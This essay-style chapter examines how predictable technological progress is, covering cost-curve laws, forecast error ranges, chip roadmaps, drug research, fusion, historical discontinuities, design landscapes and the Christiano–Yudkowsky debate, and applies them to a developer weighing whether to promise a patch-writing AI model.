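A record of announced targets can make a company look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company works towards ten goals and reaches five. If it announces only the four that look easiest and reaches three of those, the public sees a success rate of 75%, while the true rate is 50%. The company need not intend to mislead anyone, since it has good reasons not to announce plans it expects to fail.

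Companies can also set their public targets too low. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them on open problems. Depending on what counts as significant, the 2028 forecast may have come true two years early.

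Selection affects the trend lines less, because Epoch AI and METR don't let developers choose which results are published, but it still has some effect. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited staff and so may measure a model late or skip it. Developers also decide which models to release, so a graph of public models leaves out failed models they abandoned and successful ones they kept for internal use.

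OpenAI could reduce most of these doubts about its March 2028 target by publishing the test in advance. It would need to specify the kinds of research the system must do, the share it must complete without help, and the cost. It would also need to let an outside organisation choose the problems and judge the results. The patching customer asks for much of this in a contract for a far simpler product.

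## How predictable was progress in other technologies?

METR's trend for AI starts in 2019, so it can't show how reliably such trends continue over decades. Older technologies have much longer records, which researchers have used to test simple rules for forecasting costs. The histories of computer chips, medicines and fusion power show what those rules leave out.

### Two rules for falling costs

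Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting cost, $t$ is time in years, and $\mu$ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If $\mu$ is −0.10, the cost halves about every seven years.

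Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

$$y = B\,x^{-w}$$

Here, $x$ is cumulative production, and $B$ and $w$ are constants. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, $w$ is 0.32. The table applies this to a hypothetical battery that costs $100 once the factory has made 1,000.

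| Batteries made so far | Cost of the next one | Years needed if the factory makes 1,000 a year | Years needed if the total doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | $80 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,000 | $64 | 3 | 4 |
| 8,000 | $51 | 7 | 6 |
| 16,000 | $41 | 15 | 8 |

If output is constant, each 20% fall in cost takes twice as long as the one before. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, so the battery also follows Moore's law.

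If Moore's law describes the cause of progress, costs fall over time regardless of how much anyone buys, so a buyer can wait. If Wright's law does, costs fall as more units are produced, so somebody has to buy the expensive early batteries before cheap ones can exist.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these rules with four others. They collected annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years.

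| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted each formula only to earlier data, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this for every year and forecasting distance that the data allowed.

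Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well but forecast later ones badly, so it was dropped. The other five performed similarly. Wright's law was the most accurate and Moore's was close behind, while Goddard's did worse over short periods. The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Even the good formulas had large errors over long periods. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

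Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls as $y = Be^{-mt}$ while cumulative production grows as $x = Ae^{gt}$. Solving the second equation for $t$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$y = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

which is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out earlier, and the values of $w$ that Nagy and colleagues measured closely matched $m/g$.

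As a result, the data don't show whether making more of something lowers its cost or falling costs lead people to buy more. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's cost forecast was much too high or too low, the other's usually was too.

### Putting a range on a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the record of past errors to estimate how wrong a new forecast might be. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

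$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year, the cost moves by its average rate $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$. A shortage that raises this year's price also raises the starting point for next year. With an ordinary trend line, we would instead expect the price to return to the line.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average change over the previous $m$ years. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the error in the forecast and $\hat{K}$ is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, then on average

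$$\left(\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\hat{K}}\right)^2 = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks. With five past changes ($m = 5$), the two terms are equal five years ahead, but at 20 years the second is four times the first.

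Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each made from only six years of costs. The squared errors grew much as the formula predicted as forecasts looked further ahead, but they were about twice as large. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and chose its strength to match the observed errors. This guaranteed some agreement, but a single value also worked for every forecast length from one to 20 years.

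They then forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. The table uses their corrected formula and published constants.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. It was therefore safe to bet that panels would get cheaper, but promising a specific price was much riskier. By the same calculation, a manufacturer that guaranteed a price of $0.20 per watt by 2030 would have had about a 61% chance of meeting its target.

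Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The price of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, and its yearly deviations from that trend were about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% in an average year, but a typical deviation could leave the cost at more than double or less than half what the trend predicted. Extrapolations of AI measures that grow several-fold each year will probably have large errors too.

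### Chips: an industry with a timetable

These methods treat progress as something that happens to an industry, but chip makers also tried to plan it. The US industry began publishing technology roadmaps in 1992, when chips had already been improving for decades. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government agreed on what chip manufacturing would require over the next 15 years. They wrote a separate plan for each major technology involved.

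A shared plan is valuable because no company can make an advanced chip alone. A new factory needs machines, materials and design software from many suppliers, and a machine that arrives three years before the materials it requires is a bad investment. Each supplier could see from the roadmap what the others were aiming for and when. The roadmap also listed unsolved problems so that researchers could start on them early.

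In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. We can't credit the roadmap with all of that decline, because the trend began long before it and we can't observe how the industry would have done without it. The roadmap probably helped to keep the trend going by turning a forecast into a target that companies could coordinate around.

The last edition of the roadmap appeared in July 2016. It covered the period up to 2030, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016). HPCwire reported that the roadmap's writers expected shrinking transistors to stop being economical in 2021, but insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time by other means. By the time this edition appeared, the association had told participants that it would no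 longer pay for the work, according to Singer's *New roadmap, new strategy*.

The previous year, the roadmap had already switched to starting with what whole systems would need and working back to the chips, rather than starting with the manufacturing problems of smaller transistors. Its successor, described in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020), also covers data centres and quantum computing. Planning was easier while everybody agreed that the next chip should have smaller transistors, and a single timetable became less useful once companies could improve chips in many different ways.

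### Medicines: better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug research also had tools that improved quickly, but its output per dollar fell. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation.

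Scannell and his colleagues called the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay, Scannell estimated that the decline was roughly a hundredfold by 2010, even though some research tools had improved as fast as computer chips or faster. DNA sequencing is the clearest case. Someone could have correctly forecast that sequencing would become far cheaper and still been wrong to conclude that drug discovery would too.

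The decline in drug research productivity was so regular that a forecaster in 1980 who extended the trend would have done well for the next 30 years. Companies tried many remedies to get more drugs for their money, but these had no visible effect over that period. Being able to predict the decline did not give them a way to change it. The figures stop around 2010, so they don't show how productive drug research is now.

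### Fusion: a good measure and a distant goal

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. The fuel has to be hot and dense enough, and hold its heat for long enough, to release more energy than it takes to heat. Physicists multiply the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat to get a measure called the triple product.

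*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles results from more than 50 years of experiments. The table shows some of the best results for tokamaks, machines that hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | $2.0\times10^{16}$ | – |
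| 1976 | PLT | $3.2\times10^{18}$ | 2.1 times |
| 1984 | Alcator C | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | 1.6 times |
| 1995 | TFTR | $7.9\times10^{20}$ | 1.2 times |

Over the whole period, the fusion triple product doubled about every 20 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. But growth was slowing, so a forecast for 1995 based on the average rate from 1969 to 1984 would have been about 90 times too high. TFTR's tokamak record still stands after 30 years.

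The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses another design, firing lasers at a container that holds a capsule of fusion fuel. A shot in August 2017 released 3% as much energy as the lasers delivered, and one in August 2021 released 69%. In December 2022, a shot released 1.5 times the laser energy, making it the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than it received. By April 2025, the best shot had released 4.13 times the laser energy.

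The triple product fell slightly despite this jump, from $1.7\times10^{22}$ in the 2017 shot to $1.6\times10^{22}$ in the 2021 one. But the temperature more than doubled, and at the higher temperature, heat from the fusion reactions set off further reactions in the surrounding fuel. These reactions also blew the fuel apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time used in the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stopped using the measure for later NIF shots.

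A gain of 4.13 is still far from what a power station needs, because it counts the energy in the laser light but not the electricity used to produce it. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) stressed that conditions in the fuel are only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design will become commercially viable. The dates for two major tokamaks, SPARC and ITER, have both slipped since then, and Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 table projects ITER's main result for 2039.

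### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for sudden advances across the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years earlier it arrived than expected from the past trend. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine raises it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

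The researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says they collected about ninety suggestions, many in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. They investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. In many cases, the earlier trend was too unclear to be sure that the advance was surprising. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years:

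- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

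About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several features that some of the ten share. One is that the jump came when a different measure passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Grace argues that someone tracking the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump from missiles.

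Two of the jumps came from new physics. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The new superconductor came from a class of materials that physicists had not expected to superconduct at such temperatures. After its discovery, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

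Other jumps depended more on what somebody chose to build. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but there was little demand for it and it lost money for years. Jumps of at least ten years' progress appeared in 13 of the 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as height or size, but in only two of the six trends for how well a product did its job. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a builder can break a size record by sacrificing usefulness.

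The length of a jump in years also depends on how fast the technology was improving before. The 1919 flight beat the fastest ships by about 90 miles per hour, which AI Impacts counts as 351 years of progress because ships had been improving slowly. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 beat the airspeed record by about 300 miles per hour, but AI Impacts counts that as only 19 years. The curve used to describe past progress also affects the length. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on an accelerating curve that fitted warships better.

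### What the cost records leave out

The good forecasting record comes from technologies that succeeded. Nagy's data include only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production figures, which an invention that nobody bought would not have. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly getting cheaper. One was nuclear electricity in the United States, whose rising cost experts had underestimated by about a factor of three for several decades. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will succeed and get cheaper, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published ranges.

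Both studies also follow the cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a television set. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only cheaper ways to make an unchanged design. Someone in 1975 could have used a cost curve for transistors to estimate what a million of them would cost in 1995, but not to predict what people would build with them.

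Forecasts of new uses have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests watching for steady improvement in components, such as lasers and chips, that may eventually make a new product cheap enough to sell. This method only helps if somebody already knows how to make the product work.

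The developer of the patch-writing model faces the same limit. Once models can write acceptable patches, a few years of prices would be enough to forecast the cost of a patch within a reasonable range. But those prices won't exist until the first such model does, so they would not help the developer decide whether to promise that model by March 2028.

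## Is AI research more like the fields that improve steadily or those that improve erratically?

Solar panels got cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, while explosives barely improved for centuries and then became thousands of times more powerful within a few years. One possible reason is how much the parts of a design depend on one another. Researchers study this with a problem landscape, an imaginary map where each point is a possible design and its height is that design's performance. Improving a design means walking uphill. On a smooth landscape, small improvements eventually lead to the best design, but on a rugged one, many designs fall short of the best even though no small change would improve them.

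### One peak or ninety-three

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the 1980s to study evolution, and others have since applied it to technology and business. A design has $N$ parts, each of which comes in two versions, and what a part contributes depends on its own version and those of $K$ other parts. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* gives the design's performance as the average of these contributions:

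$$F(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(g_i;\, g_{i_1},\dots,g_{i_K})$$

Here $g_i$ is the version of part $i$, and $g_{i_1}$ to $g_{i_K}$ are the versions of the parts that affect it. Each contribution $f_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, with a new number for every combination of those versions.

Ten parts with two options each give 1,024 possible designs. Suppose a designer starts from a random one, changes one part at a time, and keeps only the changes that help.

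If $K$ is 0, no part affects any other, so one version of each part is better whatever the rest of the design looks like. About five of the ten parts start in the worse version. The designer can fix them in any order and reach the only peak. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) gives the general figure as $N/2$ steps for $N$ parts.

If $K$ is 9, changing any part changes the contributions of all ten, so the new design's performance is unrelated to the old one's. A design is a local peak if it beats all ten designs that differ from it by one part. Each of these 11 designs is equally likely to be the best, so a design has a 1 in 11 chance of being a peak, and the expected number of peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93. *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* derives the same result for any number of parts, $2^N/(N+1)$, which gives almost 50,000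 peaks for 20 parts.

| | $K = 0$ | $K = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of peaks | 1 | 93 |
| Typical number of improvements before the designer gets stuck | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Average height of a peak | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Expected height of the best design | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The designer gets stuck so soon when $K$ is 9 because each improvement roughly halves the number of neighbouring designs that are better still. A much better design usually exists, but comparing neighbouring designs doesn't reveal where it is.

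Changing two parts at once leaves fewer places to get stuck, since only about 18 designs beat every alternative that differs by one or two parts. However, the designer may then have to test 55 alternatives at each step instead of ten. The designer can also occasionally accept a worse design, which *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* suggests for populations stuck on low peaks. It also notes that when $K$ is small but not zero, the highest peaks lie close together, so finding one good design helps a designer find others.

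### How many parts must change together

Kauffman's model shows where a search stops, and *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) calculates how fast it proceeds. In this model, each part of a design has a cost, and changing one part also changes the costs of $d-1$ others. For instance, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt affects whatever stands next to it. An inventor picks a part at random, draws new random costs for that part and the $d-1$ others, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

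With $d = 1$ and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a new cost beats the current cost $c$ is simply $c$, and a success cuts the cost by half on average. The average rate of improvement is therefore

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -\frac{c}{2}\times c = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

where $t$ counts attempts. The solution falls in proportion to $1/t$, because success becomes rarer as the cost falls. Success becomes rarer still when several parts have to change together. Once a single part costs a tenth of the maximum, 10% of attempts succeed. If three linked parts each cost a tenth of the maximum, only 0.45% do. In general, after many attempts,

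$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table takes $\gamma$ as 1.

| Parts affected by each change | Cost after twice as many attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times |

If attempts grow in line with production, this is Wright's law, and three linked parts give roughly the 20% fall in cost per doubling of production that many industries report. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a machine with thousands of nearly independent parts can improve faster than one with a dozen tightly linked parts.

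McNerney and colleagues also explain why some technologies improve erratically. In real designs, some parts have more links than others, and the parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost. They simulated several designs with seven parts. In one, four parts tied as the hardest to improve, and the total cost fell steadily because improving any of the four lowered it. In another, one part was much harder to improve than the rest. Its cost came to make up most of the total, which stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time that part improved.

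These are simulations, and the paper proposes a test against real industries without carrying it out. Such a test would be difficult because $\gamma$ is hard to measure separately. The inventors in the model also try changes at random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* similarly criticizes this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. A designer can use a scientific theory to judge which changes are worth trying before trying them.

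### When theory can replace trial and error

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay, builds this into the landscape itself. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Random: each design's performance is independent of every other's, so only testing helps. He gives the discovery of new species as an example.
- Rugged: similar designs perform similarly, but tests say nothing about distant designs.
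- Regular: a hidden structure connects the whole landscape, so someone who understands it can predict designs that nobody has tried. His examples include protein folding.

(Kauffman's landscape with $K = 9$ is random in this sense, although biologists call it maximally rugged.)

Cunningham is interested in how much AI will speed up innovation, and he expects the largest speedup on regular landscapes. But his distinction also explains why bridge designers have an advantage over other inventors, since, as he points out, they can use Newtonian mechanics to work out the stability of *any* bridge. An engineer who could calculate the height of each peak would have no trouble with a landscape that had many.

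According to an older introduction in the same draft, rugged fields can improve for a very long time. People soon find a good way to cut hair or cook, so these crafts stop improving, whereas farming and chip design keep improving because there are still higher peaks to find. The table of ten-part designs shows the same pattern. With $K = 0$ the designer is finished after about five changes, but with $K = 9$ a typical peak is still 0.14 below the best.

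Cunningham concludes that past productivity growth is the best guide to future growth, because it reveals how rugged a field is. That goes too far, since the existence of better solutions doesn't determine how much research it takes to find them. He lists medical treatment as a rugged field, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for 60 years.

### The weights and the recipe

AI development involves searches on two different landscapes. A training program searches for good weights, and people search for a good recipe, meaning the architecture, data, objective and settings the program uses.

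A network's weights form a smoother landscape than Kauffman's model, even though the effect of each weight depends on a great many others. Kauffman's model is rugged because it gives every combination a fresh random number, while a tiny change to a network's weights changes the loss only slightly. Backpropagation also gives a direction for all the weights at once, and a false peak would have to be a dead end in billions of directions at the same time. In practice, false peaks rarely leave large language models stuck at a poor loss, and repeated runs of a sound recipe usually end at similar losses.

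Whether AI research improves steadily depends on the training objective. A network trained to predict text gets partial credit for every token, so there is nearly always some small improvement to make. Some abilities chosen as targets don't allow such gradual progress. Michaud's composite parity puzzle was one, and so is any problem that a model never solves during reinforcement learning. In both cases, the obstacle is a plateau, where small changes to the network don't improve its score, rather than a local optimum.

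Simpler tasks can make it possible to learn a harder one gradually, as they did for the parity networks. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a similar result outside AI. In a simulation by Arthur and Polak, logic circuits evolved towards several goals, and complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity had formed. A developer can therefore make a target ability easier to reach by adding easier intermediate goals, if someone knows what those goals are.

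The recipe is harder to search because nobody can calculate which changes will improve it. Developers have to change something, train a model and look at the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patching team's recipe gives a pass rate of 38%. A new data mixture lowers it to 36% and a new learning rate lowers it to 35%, so a team that tested one change at a time would reject both, even though using them together raises the pass rate to 44%.

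Small experiments let this search use much less compute, at least when researchers tune the small models thoroughly. Developers can also make the parts depend less on each other. Training methods that behave the same way at every scale, like GPT-4's, lower McNerney's $d$ because a change in size doesn't force changes elsewhere. Loss also varies across recipes in a partly regular way, since a scaling law predicts it for models that nobody has trained.

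The effects of changing a training recipe seem less predictable when the goal is to improve a single ability. A change that helps one base model may hurt another, as Cheng's team found with planning, and short tests can give misleading results, as Khatri's team found with length limits.

### Many hands or a key insight

Researchers were arguing about how steadily AI improves well before these results. In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known thinkers on AI risk, debated it at length. They were mainly concerned with whether AI would transform the world over several years or almost overnight, but the argument depended on how technologies improve in general.

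Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people want it and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. He therefore expects steady progress wherever many people spend heavily on a goal they can measure. His examples include computers, cars, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing. He argues that big jumps happen mostly in neglected fields, where the first results tend to have little practical effect. The Wright brothers had few competitors, and aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered to the economy.

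Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but argues that they may be much less useful than the invention itself. For example, two nuclear reactors with almost identical designs can behave very differently, depending on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons will have dwindled to almost none if that number is 0.999, but grown to about 22 million if it is 1.001. He thinks intelligence has similar thresholds, since chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. His other examples include the Wright Flyer, nuclear weapons, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures far better than specialists expected.

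Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building rockets or doing science. He argued that a measure can change suddenly when nobody is trying to improve it, whereas developers are trying directly to make AI useful. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. Whatever evolution selected for, he argued, a modest change to an ape's brain led to spaceflight, so such changes exist and AI researchers could find one.

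Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Go, the board game at which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he reduced this to about ten years. He agreed that this was a large jump, but attributed it to how little anyone had previously spent on Go. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a measure that improved smoothly if they look for one afterward.

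Several mechanisms could produce the steady progress that Christiano expects:

- Many parts: if teams improve the chips, the software and the data at the same time, a setback in one hardly affects the total.
- Many small discoveries: suppose discoveries vary in size so much that a typical deviation is as large as the average. A field that makes four a year will see its annual progress vary by about 50%, while one that makes 100 will see it vary by about 10%.
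- Accumulated knowledge: if progress depends on what researchers understand, and people learn at a fairly constant rate, the field may advance steadily even when one problem holds everything up.

If AI improves steadily, the most plausible explanation seems to be that its progress comes from many small discoveries. A language model's architecture is fairly uniform and has few parts worth improving separately, although the hardware and software used to train it have many. Large discoveries may also come early in a field's history, when there are more of them to find. But this doesn't guarantee steady progress, because nobody knows how many large discoveries remain.

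### Where does a field begin and end?

Christiano's rule depends on how many people work in a field, but there is more than one way to define the field. In 1903, very few people were working on powered flight, but many were working on faster transport. Similarly, thousands of companies may compete in an industry while only one start-up pursues the idea that transforms it, and the prospect of large profits may not lead the others to it sooner.

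A defender of Christiano could explain the jump by saying that the start-up's narrow field was neglected, but almost any surprise can be explained this way afterwards. To use the rule as a forecast, someone has to choose the boundary of the field in advance. AI research as a whole is now crowded, but the next important training method may be one that three people are working on.

The choice of measure also affects how steady progress looks. Nuclear weapons produced a smaller jump in destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry than in destruction per bomb.

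Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that physicists had a specific reason to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, which relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI, so he thought forecasters should start from the low historical rate of jumps. Yudkowsky does see something comparable in a general way of thinking that people have and the neural networks of 2021 lacked. If he is right, the historical rate for ordinary technologies is a poor guide to AI.

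Neither man gave much weight to a third possibility, that progress could stall for years at an obstacle and then resume. In McNerney's model, this happens when overall progress depends mostly on one part that is hard to improve.

### What has happened since 2021

The overall trend has favoured Christiano's view. He predicted in the debate that coding assistants would start out poor and gradually become more useful, speeding up programming well before AI could do everything. This is roughly what happened over the next five years. Epoch AI's index has also risen steadily since 2024. Reasoning models probably mattered a great deal, but they changed the rate of progress rather than causing a one-time jump.

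He also expected a stage when people and AI together would improve AI about twice as fast as people had before. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was uncertain, but it was almost exactly twice as fast. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could measure such a speed.

Improvements in individual abilities fit Yudkowsky's view better. Minerva's mathematics score and Mythos Preview's success at attacking Firefox both far exceeded what earlier results suggested. Christiano could answer that Claude Opus 4.6, which had managed two such attacks, was the slightly worse version his rule requires. But Mythos Preview followed within months, and those two attacks gave defenders little indication of how well it would do.

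McNerney's simulations suggest how steady and erratic improvement can occur together. An average over dozens of benchmarks resembles the design with several equally hard parts, because a delay in one ability barely affects the average while others advance. A single ability can resemble the design with one part that is harder to improve than the rest. This is an analogy, since nobody has measured which parts of a training recipe limit which abilities, but it is consistent with the index being smoother than the scores that go into it.

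Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what happens when AI can carry out AI research without people. None of this evidence settles that question, because no company has publicly shown a system that can do so.

### Steady progress and chosen abilities

Even a clear answer to whether AI research improves steadily or erratically would not tell the patching developer whether to sign the contract. Progress can be steady when nobody can steer it, as in drug research, and abrupt progress can still reach an intended goal. The first nuclear weapons were one of the sharpest jumps on record, yet the scientists who built them had chosen the goal years earlier and had calculated that a chain reaction was possible. Cunningham would call this a regular landscape, because their theory covered devices that nobody had built.

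The developer has no such theory for patching, but it can test how much the parts of its recipe depend on one another. Suppose the team is considering four changes, such as a new data mixture and a longer limit on reasoning. It could train 16 small models, one for every combination of changes, and measure how much probability each assigns to known repairs. If the changes add 2, 3, 1 and 4 points separately and about 10 together, engineers can work on them one at a time and add up the gains. If all four together add only 3 points, or 20, the changes interact, and a forecast based on separate tests would be badly wrong. The result might still change at full size, so the team would need to repeat the test with somewhat larger models.

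The team should run the same 16 models on known attacks, because the specification calls for a model that is good at repairing flaws and bad at exploiting them. Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how quickly people make progress, but if every change that improves repairs also improves attacks, each improvement takes the developer further from the model it promised.
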